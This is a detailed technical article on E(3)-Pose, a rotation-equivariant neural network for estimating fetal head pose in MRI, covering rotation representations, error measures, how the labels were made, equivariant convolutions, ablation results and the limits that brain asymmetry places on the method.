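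These jumps are a problem because a neural network's output normally changes gradually as its input changes. If two nearly identical images have opposite arrows as their correct answers, the output has to pass through values in between. An arrow of length zero, for example, means no turn at all, which is wrong by about 180 degrees. For Euler angles, which describe an orientation as three turns in sequence, *Revisiting the Continuity of Rotation Representations in Neural Networks* (2020) proves that any continuous method of calculating them must be wrong by exactly 180 degrees for at least one orientation.

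*On the Continuity of Rotation Representations in Neural Networks* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2018) showed that every description with four or fewer numbers has such jumps, and that five numbers are enough to avoid them. The researchers trained small networks to convert rotation matrices into different descriptions, and tested them on 100,000 rotations. With quaternions, axis-angle vectors and Euler angles, most errors were below 25 degrees, but some reached 180. With continuous descriptions of five or six numbers, no error exceeded 2 degrees.

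Zhou and colleagues in effect treated q and −q as equally correct during training, because they converted each output back into a matrix before calculating its error. The networks using quaternions still made the large errors. The jumps would matter less for an adult's head, which hardly turns during a scan.

E(3)-Pose avoids the jumps by predicting the directions of the head's three axes, which takes nine numbers. If the head turns by 2 degrees, none of these directions changes by more than 2 degrees. But the predicted directions may not be exactly at right angles. The computer corrects this with singular value decomposition, a standard calculation that separates the stretching in a matrix from the rotation or reflection. Discarding the stretching gives the closest set of three perpendicular axes. The computer then sets the sign of the left-right axis so that the result is a rotation and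 not a mirror image.

Nine numbers are more than necessary, since two of the axes determine the third. Zhou and colleagues found that networks predicting two axes did better than networks predicting all nine numbers. However, they used a different method to make the axes in the nine-number predictions perpendicular, which keeps the first axis fixed and adjusts the others. Geist and colleagues recommend either two axes or nine numbers with singular value decomposition over the shorter descriptions. Predicting the third axis seems to help E(3)-Pose on difficult images. When the team trained the model on dHCP, predicting only two axes raised the average error on Navigators from 13.9 to 26.1 degrees but made little difference on research scans.

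### Two measures of error

Subtracting one rotation matrix from another does not give a rotation. As Ntagkas, Tsakonas and colleagues (2025), in *Learning and Optimization with 3D Orientations*, explain, the difference between two orientations is itself a rotation, which comes from multiplying matrices. The team therefore defines rotation error as the angle of the single turn that would carry the estimated orientation onto the true one:

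θ = arccos((trace(R R̂⁻¹) − 1) / 2)

R is the true rotation matrix and R̂ is the estimate. R R̂⁻¹ is the rotation that would correct the estimate, and its angle θ is the error. The trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries, and for a rotation by θ about any axis it equals 1 + 2 cos θ. The error is 0 for a perfect estimate and at most 180 degrees. Random guesses would average about 126 degrees.

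On Navigators, E(3)-Pose had an average rotation error of 9.4 degrees after training on Research-Fetal. A point at a distance d from the axis of the error moves by 2d sin(θ/2), so for a point 50 mm away this is

2 × 50 mm × sin(4.7°) ≈ 8 mm

or nearly the thickness of three slices. Points closer to the axis move less.

Slices usually tilt by less than the full rotation error. For example, if the estimate is off only by a rotation about the left-right axis, a sagittal slice rotates within its own plane and still shows the head in profile. If the axis of the error is random, a rotation error of 9.4 degrees tilts a slice by about 7.4 degrees on average.

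An average can also hide a few large errors. If 19 estimates in 20 were perfect and the other was off by 180 degrees, the average error would be 9 degrees, but the standard deviation would be about 39 degrees. The standard deviation on Navigators was 7.5 degrees, so such reversals must have been rare.

The second measure, average absolute distance (AAD), combines errors in rotation and position. The computer places points on the brain's surface using the true pose, places them again using the estimated pose, and averages the distances between the two:

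AAD = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖(R pᵢ + t) − (R̂ pᵢ + t̂)‖

Here pᵢ is one of N surface points in the head's own coordinates, and t̂ is the estimated position. On a sphere 80 mm across, a rotation error of 9.4 degrees alone gives an AAD of about 5 mm. Adding a position error of 3.8 mm raises this to a little over 6 mm, close to the 6.3 mm the team measured on Navigators.

AAD is a better guide to how much tissue a badly aimed slice would miss, but it depends on the size of the brain. On Clinical-Young, the average rotation error was 9.1 degrees, almost the same as on Navigators, but the AAD was only 3.0 mm because the brains are smaller and the position errors lower. The lower AAD therefore doesn't mean that the method estimates rotation more accurately in young fetuses.

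### Where the true poses came from

Nobody knows the exact pose of a head in the womb, so both measures compare the network's estimate with a label that is itself an estimate. For Research-Fetal, dHCP and Clinical-Young, the team derived the labels from brain and eye masks. The left-right axis runs from the centre of the left eye to the centre of the right. To get the back-to-front axis, they took the line from the centre of the brain to the midpoint between the eyes and rotated it by 25 degrees about the left-right axis, because the eyes are lower than the brain's centre. A radiologist checked every pose visually.

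Small mistakes in marking the eyes can noticeably change these labels. Moving the centre of one eye by 2 mm can turn the left-right axis by almost 4 degrees if the eyes are 30 mm apart, and by almost 6 degrees if they are 20 mm apart, as they might be in a younger fetus. The 25-degree correction is the same for every fetus, although heads vary in shape. An error in this angle would tilt coronal and axial slices but not sagittal ones. The paper does not report how far two people's labels for the same scan would differ, so it is unclear how much of an average error of, say, 5 degrees comes from the labels.

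Labels based on the eyes may also favor methods that detect the eyes. The team makes a similar point about the method of Hoffmann and colleagues, which did about as well as E(3)-Pose on Research-Fetal.

Labelling all 1,210 volumes in Navigators by hand would have been slow, so the team used the detailed slices taken between them. The scanner had recorded the position and angle of each slice in its own coordinates, P̃. Slice-to-volume registration then estimated where the slice lay within the head, P. Together these give the head pose:

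T = P̃ P⁻¹

For example, if a slice was horizontal in the scanner but cut the head at 20 degrees to its axial plane, the head must have been tilted by 20 degrees.

The registration does not always produce the same result, so the team ran it ten times and kept slices whose poses were within 8 degrees and 8 mm of the average. They then corrected a subset of the poses by hand. In an earlier version of the paper, the team said they had corrected the poses in every navigator volume.

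Agreement between the ten runs shows only that the registration is consistent, since all ten could make the same mistake. The filter may also make the test easier than a real examination, because registration is most likely to be inconsistent when the head moves a lot or when a slice contains little recognisable anatomy. Tracking matters most for the slices with the most movement.

Timing is also a problem, because the label describes the head when the scanner took the slice, while the network estimates the pose from a navigator taken about a second earlier. If the head moved in between, a correct estimate of its pose in the navigator would count as an error unless somebody corrected the label. The delay does make the test slightly more realistic, because a scanner would have to aim the slice using the same outdated information.

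Because of these uncertainties, a difference of one or two degrees between methods on Navigators means little, even with more than a thousand volumes. If the labels were typically wrong by 5 degrees and the network by 8, and the two errors were unrelated, the measured error would be about 9.4 degrees. The network may therefore be somewhat more accurate than its measured error suggests. The labels are good enough to identify a method that often gets the head backwards or has an average error of 40 degrees, but not to show whether E(3)-Pose is accurate to within 2 or 3 degrees. That would take a more precise reference, such as a physical model of a fetal head placed in the scanner at known angles.

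## Rotation equivariance: a network whose answer turns with the head

When a fetus turns its head by 30 degrees, the correct estimate of its orientation turns by 30 degrees too. An ordinary CNN has to learn this from examples. In E(3)-Pose, it follows from the arithmetic of the network that estimates rotation. If the whole volume turns, the three arrows that the network predicts turn with it, whatever weights the network has learned. This property is equivariance: transforming the input transforms the output in a matching, known way. In symbols,

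φ(f∘g⁻¹) = ρ(g) φ(f)

Here f is the volume, φ is the network and g is a transformation such as a rotation. The rotated volume is f∘g⁻¹, because its brightness at a point x is the brightness of f at g⁻¹x, the point that g moves to x. The matrix ρ(g) applies the matching transformation to the output. So rotating the volume and then running the network gives the same result as running the network and then rotating its output.

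### A quarter turn

Suppose the fetus faces along the scan's y axis, so its "front" arrow is (0, 1, 0). Turning the volume 90 degrees about the vertical axis, anticlockwise as seen from above, moves any point (a, b, c) to (−b, a, c). A nose 50 mm in front of the brain's centre moves from (0, 50, 0) to (−50, 0, 0), and the front arrow changes from (0, 1, 0) to (−1, 0, 0). The "up" arrow, (0, 0, 1), does not change.

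If an equivariant network gives (0, 1, 0) for the first volume, it must give (−1, 0, 0) for the second, even if no head in its training data faced that way. Its errors rotate too, so an estimate that is 5 degrees off before the turn is still 5 degrees off afterwards. Equivariance alone therefore does not make a network accurate, and a network with random weights is as equivariant as a trained one. But once training makes an equivariant network accurate for a head in one orientation, the network is equally accurate for that head in every orientation.

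Invariance means that transforming the input does not change the output: φ(f∘g⁻¹) = φ(f). Rotation invariance would suit a network that only had to detect whether a scan contains a brain, but a rotation-invariant network could not estimate orientation, because it would give the same arrows however the head was turned. But E(3)-Pose's arrows should be invariant to shifts, since moving a head sideways does not change the way it faces.

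In data augmentation, the computer rotates the training volumes at random and rotates the correct answers to match. An ordinary CNN trained this way can become nearly equivariant on images similar to its training data, but this is not guaranteed for other images.

Mathematicians call a set of transformations a group if doing any two in a row gives another member of the set and every member can be undone. Four groups matter here:

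| Group | Shifts | Rotations | Reflections |
|---|---|---|---|
| E(3) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SE(3) | Yes | Yes | No |
| O(3) | No | Yes | Yes |
| SO(3) | No | Yes | No |

A moving head only shifts and rotates, so SE(3) would be enough to describe its motion. Muthukrishnan and colleagues chose E(3) because reflections help the network handle the similarity between the left and right halves of the head.

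### Why ordinary convolutions cannot do this

An ordinary convolution respects shifts because it uses the same kernel everywhere, but the kernel does not turn when the head does.

A kernel with a weight of 1 just to the right of its centre, −1 just to the left, and 0 elsewhere subtracts the brightness of the left voxel from that of the right. At an edge with dark fluid (brightness 0) on the left and bright tissue (brightness 1) on the right, its output is 1. After a quarter turn, the edge separates front from back. The left and right voxels are now equally bright, so the output is 0 and the kernel misses the edge. A CNN needs a second kernel to detect the turned edge, more kernels for the angles in between, and later layers that treat all of these kernels' outputs consistently.

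A kernel whose weights depend only on the distance from its centre would avoid the problem, because rotating it leaves it unchanged. But Diaz, Geiger and McKinley (2023) point out in *Leveraging SO(3)-steerable convolutions for pose-robust semantic segmentation in 3D medical data* that a network limited to such kernels could not detect the direction of an edge, the kind of information that reveals a head's orientation.

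### Filters that produce arrows

The solution is to let the network store arrows at each voxel as well as single numbers. In *3D Steerable CNNs*, Weiler, Geiger and colleagues (2018) contrast a field of arrows with a colour photograph. Both have three numbers at each point, which in the photograph are for red, green and blue. Turning the photograph only moves these numbers to new places. Turning a field of arrows moves each arrow to its new place and also turns the arrow itself, which mixes its three numbers.

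E(3)-Pose uses features of orders 0, 1 and 2. A feature of order l consists of 2l + 1 numbers that mix when the image turns, so single numbers (scalars) have order 0 and arrows (vectors) have order 1. A feature of order 2 has five numbers and can describe a direction with no front or back, such as the line of a bright streak.

The first layer has to turn brightness into arrows. Its filter K holds an arrow in each cell instead of a number, and the output is the sum of these arrows, each multiplied by the brightness beneath it:

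output(x) = Σ K(u) · input(x + u)

For the output to turn with the image, the filter has to satisfy

K(ru) = r K(u)

for every rotation r. In other words, if a rotation carries one cell to another, it must also carry the first cell's arrow to the second's.

This condition leaves very little choice. Pick a cell u and consider rotations about the line from the filter's centre through u. They leave u where it is, so they must also leave its arrow unchanged. An arrow pointing sideways would swing round, and only an arrow along the line would stay put. K(u) therefore has to point along the radius, either straight out from the centre or straight in towards it. Cells at the same distance from the centre must have arrows of the same length, because some rotation carries each one to the other. The filter must therefore be

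K(u) = a(|u|) · u/|u|

where u/|u| is an arrow of length 1 pointing outwards, and a(|u|) is a number that depends only on distance. At the centre itself, where there is no outward direction, the arrow is zero.

If a is positive, such a filter adds up arrows pointing towards the neighbouring voxels, giving more weight to the brighter ones. In evenly bright tissue, the arrows cancel out. At an edge, the sum points towards the bright side, and if the image turns, the sum turns with it.

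An unrestricted 5 by 5 by 5 filter that produced three numbers would have 3 × 125 = 375 weights to learn. E(3)-Pose builds *a* as a weighted sum of five fixed functions of distance, so it learns only five weights.

### The general rule

For features of any order, Weiler and colleagues show that the filter must satisfy

K(ru) = ρ_out(r) K(u) ρ_in(r)⁻¹

where ρ_in and ρ_out describe how the input and output features turn. They also prove that every equivariant linear map between such features is a convolution with a filter of this kind, so the restriction excludes nothing useful. The solution is a sum of fixed patterns with learned weights:

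K(u) = Σ w_jm · a_m(|u|) · Q_j Y_j(u/|u|)

Only the weights w_jm are learned. The a_m are the fixed functions of distance, and Q_j is a table of fixed numbers that arranges the result into a filter of the right size. The Y_j are spherical harmonics, a standard set of patterns on a sphere. The pattern of degree 0 is the same everywhere. The three patterns of degree 1 are each positive on one half of the sphere and negative on the other, and together they form the outward arrow u/|u|. Patterns of higher degree vary more finely.

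The orders of the input and output determine which degrees the filter may use:

|l_in − l_out| ≤ j ≤ l_in + l_out

Including reflections adds a condition on parity. Under inversion, which swaps every point with the one opposite it through the centre, a feature with odd parity changes sign and one with even parity does not. Brightness is even, an ordinary vector is odd, and a pseudovector is an arrow with even parity. The harmonics have parities too, and parities combine by multiplication, as described in *e3nn* (Geiger and Smidt, 2022), a paper on the software library of that name. So j must be even if the input and output have the same parity, and odd if they differ.

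| Input | Output | Degrees allowed with rotations only | Degrees allowed with reflections too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | Scalar | 0 | 0 |
| Scalar | Vector | 1 | 1 |
| Vector | Vector | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Vector | Pseudovector | 0, 1, 2 | 1 |
| Scalar | Pseudovector | 1 | None |

"Scalar" here means an even-parity scalar, such as brightness. The last row means that no single filter can produce a pseudovector from the brightness image, so the network needs more than one layer to make one.

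### Pooling and non-linearities

The steps between convolutions must also be equivariant, and the usual ones are not. One common step replaces negative numbers with zero. Applied to each component of an arrow, it would leave the front arrow (0, 1, 0) unchanged but erase the same arrow after a quarter turn, (−1, 0, 0). *Theoretical Aspects of Group Equivariant Neural Networks*, a 2020 review, confirms that rules applied to each number separately are equivariant only for scalars. E(3)-Pose instead multiplies each arrow by a number between 0 and 1 that the network calculates from the surrounding features. This changes the arrow's length but not its direction.

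Pooling, the step that shrinks the image, has a similar problem. Ordinary max-pooling keeps the largest number from each small block of voxels. If a block contained the arrows (3, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0), pooling each component separately would give (3, 2, 0), which matches neither arrow. E(3)-Pose instead keeps the longest arrow in each block, which in this example is (3, 0, 0).

Since every layer passes a rotation on to the next, the whole chain is equivariant.

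### The network and its voxels

The rotation network takes a volume of 64 by 64 by 64 voxels, cropped around the brain mask and scaled so that the brain fills 60% of its size. Each of the network's four levels applies two equivariant convolutions with 5 by 5 by 5 kernels, followed by normalisation (which keeps the features at a similar scale) and pooling. The first level produces 8 scalars, 4 vectors and 2 features of order 2, in both parities, and these numbers double at each later level. The network outputs one pseudovector for the left-right direction and two vectors for front and up.

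The design follows a network that Diaz and colleagues built to label structures in brain MRI. They chose larger kernels than usual because a kernel three voxels wide has too few cells to represent the finer harmonics. In their tests, the larger kernels performed better with the same number of learned weights.

The finished network is only approximately equivariant, because its images are made of voxels. A quarter turn maps a cubic grid exactly onto itself, but after a 30-degree turn the rotated voxels no longer line up with the grid, so the computer has to estimate the brightness between voxels. Pooling makes this worse, and can also break equivariance to shifts, since moving the head by one voxel changes which voxels are pooled together.

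The approximation can be good in practice. Weiler and colleagues trained a network to recognise eight Tetris blocks, each in one fixed orientation, then tested it on blocks turned at random. It identified the block correctly 99% of the time, compared with 27% for an ordinary CNN.

In fetal scans, the guarantee is limited because it applies only when everything in the volume turns together. When a fetus turns, the mother's tissue stays where it is, and the dark band from the previous slice may not turn with the head either. Cropping removes most of the mother's tissue but leaves the band, so the network still has to learn from examples to ignore it.

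### Replacing the equivariant convolutions

To measure what equivariance contributes, Muthukrishnan and colleagues replaced all the equivariant convolutions with standard ones. The table gives the average rotation error in degrees.

| Trained on | Tested on | E(3)-Pose | Standard convolutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research-Fetal | Research-Fetal | 5.1 | 6.9 |
| Research-Fetal | dHCP | 7.4 | 7.5 |
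| Research-Fetal | Clinical-Young | 9.1 | 10.3 |
| Research-Fetal | Navigators | 9.4 | 18.0 |
| dHCP | dHCP | 7.3 | 7.5 |
| dHCP | Research-Fetal | 5.7 | 11.2 |
| dHCP | Clinical-Young | 12.1 | 53.3 |
| dHCP | Navigators | 13.9 | 80.2 |

When the test scans came from the same dataset as the training scans, equivariance reduced the error by less than 2 degrees. It halved the error when the networks were trained on Research-Fetal and tested on Navigators. The standard network trained on dHCP was barely usable on Navigators, with an average error of 80.2 degrees, compared with about 126 for random guesses.

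During training, the team rotated the volumes at random to any orientation, so the ablation compares equivariance plus this augmentation with the augmentation alone. The augmentation alone was nearly as good only on familiar kinds of image.

Equivariance to rotation probably helps with blurred and noisy images because the restricted filters have far fewer weights, so the network has less capacity to memorise details peculiar to the training scans. In one of Weiler and colleagues' experiments, on classifying protein shapes, an equivariant network with about 144,000 weights was more accurate than an ordinary one with 15.9 million, although both were trained on randomly rotated examples. It is therefore unclear how much of E(3)-Pose's advantage comes from equivariance itself and how much from having fewer weights. Testing a much smaller standard CNN would help to separate the two effects.

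A standard network might also have done better with settings chosen for it. However, the team tuned the training of three other pose-estimation methods that use ordinary CNNs, and these did no better on Navigators than the ablated network trained on Research-Fetal. The three methods' average errors ranged from 22.6 to 65.0 degrees.

Navigators includes only nine fetuses, so a few difficult cases have a large effect on the average. After training on Research-Fetal, the standard network's error for one fetus at 28 weeks was 32.4 degrees, compared with 13.6 for E(3)-Pose. For two other fetuses, the networks' errors differed by no more than about half a degree. E(3)-Pose's advantage after training on dHCP is too large to come from one or two unusual fetuses.

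### Rotated inputs and training speed

In another test, the team rotated the Research-Fetal test volumes through a wide range of angles. E(3)-Pose's error varied less with the angle than any other method's they tried. Equivariance should produce this result, and it suggests that the voxel grid does little harm here. But these were clean research scans rotated by a computer, so the test did not include a dark band that stayed still while the head moved.

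Over the first 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data), E(3)-Pose's error also fell sooner than the standard network's, both on scans like the training ones and on Navigators. But each epoch may take longer. Diaz and colleagues measured 518 seconds per epoch for their equivariant network and 400 for an ordinary one. Their equivariant network also needed more memory, 13.3 GB compared with 7.8 GB.

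The extra computation can be avoided after training. The learned weights are then fixed, so the computer can add up the patterns in each filter once and store the result as an ordinary kernel. E(3)-Pose takes 0.3 seconds per volume, including finding the brain. This is the same as the ordinary CNN methods and well within the one-second limit.

### Should symmetry be built in or learned?

In the MIT News article, Ouyang presents it as a strength that principles of physics are "baked into the neural network" instead of learned from data. Many machine-learning researchers would be sceptical of this approach. They often cite the "bitter lesson", Richard Sutton's 2019 argument that methods with built-in human knowledge tend to lose in the long run to general methods with more data and computing power.

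Sceptics can point to AlphaFold 3, a prominent model that predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules without an equivariant architecture, although the laws governing molecules are the same in every orientation. *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) reports that the developers of AlphaFold 3 and of a model that generates molecular shapes found no benefit in equivariant designs and used data augmentation instead. Ordinary networks are also simpler and tend to make better use of graphics processors.

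Brehmer and colleagues tested this question by training two transformers to predict the motion of colliding objects, one equivariant under E(3) and one not. With little data, the equivariant model was much better, but data augmentation closed the gap when the ordinary model could train for thousands of epochs. With practically unlimited data, the equivariant model still had about half the error for the same amount of computation. The ordinary model would need about 13 times as much computation to match it, according to their fitted curve. But they measured computation in theoretical operations, and real training times for the same number of operations could differ by a factor of ten.

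Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found a stronger effect in networks that predict the forces between atoms. In such studies the error typically falls as

error ≈ F / C^γ

where C is the amount of computation. Brehmer and colleagues found a lower F for the equivariant model but similar values of γ, so its relative advantage stayed about the same. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found that γ was higher for equivariant networks, and higher still for those using features of higher order, so the advantage grew with scale. This held when they measured hours on a graphics processor instead of theoretical operations. Adding a penalty for breaking the symmetry to an ordinary network's loss did not have the same benefit.

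Their networks differed in more than symmetry, so their comparison isolates the effect of symmetry less well than Brehmer and colleagues' comparison does. But γ also rose when they increased the order of the features within a single design. Both studies contradict the common assumption that equivariance is useful only when data are scarce, but neither came near the scale of the largest AI models, so they do not refute the bitter lesson.

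Equivariance is not always better when data are scarce, either. *How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?* (2022) found that augmentation did better than invariant architectures at smaller scales and could also help on unfamiliar kinds of data. Diaz and colleagues had mixed results in brain MRI. Their equivariant network outlined tumours better than an ordinary one, with or without augmentation. In a second task, they trained networks on only seven scans to label healthy brain structures, and the ordinary network did about as well as the equivariant one on heads in the usual position. Turning the heads by less than 20 degrees was enough to lower the ordinary network's accuracy, but training it on fully rotated scans largely fixed this.

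Several features of fetal head tracking favour building the symmetry into the network. A fetus can face any direction, so the network must handle every orientation. The team had training scans from only 114 people in Research-Fetal and 148 in dHCP, while Ngo and Ravanbakhsh had 34 million molecular structures. Most importantly, the training scans differed from the navigators the network would be used on. The two scaling studies mainly tested networks on data like their training data, so they provide little evidence about cases where the two differ, which is where E(3)-Pose gained most.

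E(3)-Pose needed training scans with artificial dark bands as well as equivariance. When the team stopped adding these bands to the Research-Fetal training scans, the model's error on Navigators rose from 9.4 to 16.2 degrees, nearly as much as when they removed equivariance. The network had to learn what dark bands look like from examples, because a rule about rotation contains no information about them.

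Equivariance could also matter less as hospitals collect more navigators. The standard network was nearly as accurate as E(3)-Pose on scans like those it had trained on, so training it on navigators from a few hundred fetuses might remove most of the difference. Until such a dataset exists, the ablation is a good reason to build rotation equivariance into the network.

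## Heads and other objects that are not mirror-symmetric

Doctors usually order a fetal MRI because an ultrasound looked suspicious, and some abnormalities affect only one side of the brain. E(3)-Pose builds in the head's mirror symmetry by representing the left-right direction as a pseudovector, an arrow that stays the same when the head is swapped for its mirror image. If an abnormality breaks that symmetry, the method could do worst on the patients who most need good slices.

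### Exact and approximate symmetry

A head is exactly symmetric if reflecting the scan through the midline plane leaves every voxel as it was:

f∘m⁻¹ = f

where f is the volume and m is the reflection. No real head meets this condition. Muthukrishnan and colleagues call their symmetry assumption "only an approximation", which rests on the low resolution of navigators.

Asymmetry in a head harms the method less than one might expect, because the network has to give a head and its mirror image the same pose, which is correct for any head. For example, the mirror image of a head with a tumour on the left is a head with a tumour on the right, facing the same way.

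If a head is exactly symmetric, its scan and mirror image are identical, so reflection must leave the network's three arrows unchanged. This guarantees that the front and up arrows lie in the midline plane and the left-right arrow is at right angles to it, whatever the network's weights. A one-sided tumour removes this guarantee, so the front arrow can swing to the side.

The size of the swing depends on the size of the asymmetry. Any scan is the sum of a symmetric part and a remainder, a, that changes sign on reflection. If s(a) is the sideways component of the front arrow, reflecting the head reverses it:

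s(−a) = −s(a)

So s is zero when a is zero, and if the network's output changes gradually, a small asymmetry causes only a small sideways error. How much asymmetry the network can tolerate remains an open question.

### Normal differences between left and right

The two hemispheres of a healthy fetal brain are nearly equal in volume. *Sex differences in fetal intracranial volumes assessed by in utero MR imaging* (Griffiths, Jarvis and colleagues, 2023) measured both hemispheres in 200 normal fetuses at 18 to 37 weeks. They differed by about 2% on average and by 8.8% at most, and neither side was consistently larger. Some of the 2% is probably measurement error, since two people outlining the same brain differed by 1.27% on average.

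If one hemisphere is 40 mm wide and the other has the same shape but 2% more volume, the larger one is about 0.3 mm wider. For the most lopsided brain in the study, the difference would be about 1.1 mm. Navigator voxels measure 4 to 6 mm, and each averages the signal from the tissue inside it. Moving the edge of the brain by 0.3 mm within a 5 mm voxel changes that voxel's brightness by about 5% of the contrast between brain and fluid, a change easily lost in a noisy image.

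The brain's two hemispheres can have equal volumes without being mirror images. In adults, the right frontal lobe extends across the midline at the front and the left occipital lobe extends across it at the back, although neither hemisphere is larger. This twist is called Yakovlevian torque. Griffiths and colleagues had the impression that fetal brains lack this twist, but they did not measure it.

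The ventricles, the fluid spaces inside the brain, can also differ between sides. A normal ventricle is 4.5 to 7.6 mm wide (Alluhaybi, Altuhaini and Ahmad, 2022, *Fetal Ventriculomegaly*). That is one or two navigator voxels, so a difference of about a millimetre would be hard to see.

### Simulated lesions

To test larger asymmetries, Muthukrishnan and colleagues added a simulation to the June 2026 version of their paper. They placed artificial lesions on one side of the brain in test scans from Research-Fetal. The pose estimates stayed stable for lesions of 10 to 30 mm, which the team compares to ventriculomegaly, but became unreliable for lesions of 40 to 70 mm, which it compares to large tumours. For the larger lesions, a variant of E(3)-Pose that uses an ordinary vector instead of the pseudovector was more accurate.

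This may be because the variant has to find the left-right axis from whatever asymmetry the image contains, which is slight in a healthy head but strong in one with a large tumour. An ordinary left-right arrow reverses when the head is reflected. Reflecting an exactly symmetric head leaves it unchanged, so the arrow would have to equal its own reversal, and its left-right component would be zero.

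The comparison with ventriculomegaly probably makes the test look easier than it was. Doctors diagnose ventriculomegaly when a ventricle is at least 10 mm wide, and call it severe from 16 mm. These figures are for one ventricle, but the asymmetry depends on the difference between the two. *Fetal Brain Tumors, a Challenge in Prenatal Diagnosis, Counselling, and Therapy* (Bedei, Huisman and colleagues, 2022) describes a fetus with ventricles of 18 mm on the left and 11 mm on the right. The left one counts as severely enlarged, but the difference is only 7 mm. A lesion of 10 to 30 mm with nothing opposite it is usually a greater asymmetry, although a ventricle is long and curved and can hold more fluid than a round lesion of the same width.

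The E(3)-Pose team also cites Bedei and colleagues for the size of tumours, whose four cases do not all fit the simulation. Two of the tumours reached 70 mm, but one lay on the midline and the other filled the back of the skull. The other two were in the left hemisphere and measured 38 and 43 mm at their longest on scans before birth, near the bottom of the range where E(3)-Pose broke down. One of these had grown to 65 mm by the day of birth, so very large one-sided tumours do occur.

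A limit in millimetres may also be too high for young fetuses. The computer scales every brain to the same size before estimating rotation, so a lesion's size relative to the brain matters more than its absolute size. By Griffiths and colleagues' measurements, the average brain at 28 to 30 weeks has about three times the volume of one at 18 to 23 weeks, and so is roughly 1.5 times as wide. After scaling, a 30 mm lesion in the younger group is therefore as large as one of about 44 mm in the older group. The average age in Research-Fetal is 29 weeks, so a lesion size that was safe in the simulation might not be safe at 20 weeks, when many women have their MRI.

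A real tumour can cause further difficulties by pushing the surrounding brain aside, blocking the flow of fluid and enlarging the whole head. The Research-Fetal scans are also cleaner than navigators, so the simulation is weak evidence of how the model would perform on a navigator with both a lesion and a dark band.

A lesion could also affect the estimate of position if the U-Net does not recognise it as brain. Suppose the brain is a sphere 80 mm across, and the mask leaves out a round tumour 40 mm across that fills the space between the midline and the surface. The estimated centre would be about 3 mm off, or the thickness of one slice. Switching to the variant would not fix this, because both versions find the centre the same way.

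### How common large asymmetries are

Enlarged ventricles (ventriculomegaly) are by far the more common of the two conditions. Alluhaybi and colleagues put the rate at 2 per 1,000 live births, and Goidescu, Nemeti and colleagues (2026), in *Mild Ventriculomegaly, Ventricular Asymmetry, and Posterior Fossa Variants*, put it at 1 to 2 per 1,000. Goidescu and colleagues report that in half of cases only one side is enlarged. *Prenatal diagnosis of chromosomal aberrations by chromosomal microarray analysis in foetuses*, a study of fetuses with ventriculomegaly who had genetic tests, found a higher share, 368 of 548 (67%). A hospital using E(3)-Pose would therefore see one-sided enlargement regularly.

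Brain tumours in fetuses are extremely rare. Bedei and colleagues give a rate of 0.34 per million live births. *Congenital glioblastoma* (Orzeł, Pruszek and colleagues, 2023) gives a rate of 1.1 to 3.6 per 100,000 for all congenital brain tumours. Bedei and colleagues estimate that doctors find about a tenth of those before birth, which would mean 1 to 4 prenatal diagnoses per million. These estimates differ, but by either one ventriculomegaly is hundreds or thousands of times more common.

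Large bleeds and cysts would add to the number of badly asymmetric brains, so the tumour rate is a lower limit on how common they are. The objection still holds for this small group of very sick fetuses, but it is weak for the asymmetry doctors see most often, at least if real ventricles behave like the simulated lesions.

### Knowing when to switch

Muthukrishnan and colleagues propose the variant without the pseudovector as a fallback for large one-sided lesions. Using it for every fetus would be simpler but can increase the rotation error. After training on Research-Fetal, the average error on Navigators was 10.9 degrees for the variant and 9.4 for the standard version, a difference too small to mean much given the uncertainty in the labels. After training on dHCP, the averages were 20.6 and 13.9 degrees. The increase was mostly in difficult cases. For one fetus at 28 weeks, the error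 rose from 24.4 to 45.3 degrees.

So a person or a program has to choose between the two. E(3)-Pose outputs a pose with no measure of how reliable it is, even when the brain is badly distorted.

The technologist could choose the version before the scan. Bedei and colleagues write that doctors typically first suspect a fetal brain tumour on ultrasound, so the hospital would usually know about a large one in advance. This is probably the most practical answer, but the ultrasound may be out of date or, as MERIDIAN showed, wrong. One tumour in Bedei and colleagues' series measured 42 mm at its longest on an MRI and 70 mm on an ultrasound nine days later. It is also unclear from the simulation which version to use for a lesion between 30 and 40 mm.

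Another option is to run both versions on every navigator and compare their estimates. Each takes 0.3 seconds, so both should finish before the slice is due. A large difference would warn of a possible problem but would not show which estimate is better. The variant also does worse when a dark band or coarse voxels hide the anatomy, so the estimates could differ even for a healthy head. A difference that lasted through many navigators would point more strongly to a lesion, because the dark band moves with each slice while a tumour stays in the same place in the head.

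A large correction to put the three arrows at right angles might also be a sign of error, though arrows already at right angles can still point the wrong way. The paper tests neither of these checks.

Muthukrishnan and colleagues plan to work on networks that output a probability for each possible orientation and use the head's earlier movements. The earlier movements would help to catch a sudden false reversal, since a head rarely turns right round between two navigators. They would help less with a tumour, which could tilt every estimate by a similar amount, so that the estimated pose followed the head smoothly but every slice came out oblique.

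Adding artificial lesions to the training scans may make switching unnecessary. The team did the same with dark bands, which greatly reduced the error on real navigators. The network's symmetry allows this, because a head with a lesion and its mirror image also have the same pose. If training on lesions did not help, that would be better evidence that the pseudovector itself is the problem, and not just the network's unfamiliarity with tumours.

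These results all come from simulated lesions, and the team leaves real pathological cases to future work. Some patients in Clinical-Young may have had brain abnormalities, since these were ordinary hospital scans, but the paper does not report their results separately. The older landmark method of Hoffmann and colleagues has at least been tested on a small group of fetuses with enlarged fluid spaces. A similar test of E(3)-Pose on one-sided ventriculomegaly should be feasible, because the condition is common and often the reason for the scan. Tumours are so rare that a useful sample would probably have to come from many hospitals.

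### Organs with looser symmetry

Muthukrishnan and colleagues suggest extending the method to the heart, the lungs and the adult brain, where the symmetry is less exact. The adult brain is still nearly symmetric, but adult scans often have voxels of about 1 mm, fine enough to show the twist between the hemispheres. The right lung usually has three lobes and the left has two. The heart has no useful mirror plane, and it changes shape as it beats, so a shift and a rotation don't fully describe its motion.

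For such organs, the team points to research on approximately equivariant networks by Wang, Yu and Walters (2022). In such a network, the two sides of the equation for equivariance may differ by a small amount ε:

‖φ(f∘g⁻¹) − ρ(g) φ(f)‖ ≤ ε

The researchers loosen the symmetry by letting a filter's weights vary somewhat where a strictly symmetric network would keep them the same, so the network can learn to depart from the symmetry when that fits the data better. On simulated turbulence and measured jet flows, such networks predicted the motion better than both strictly symmetric networks and networks with no symmetry built in.

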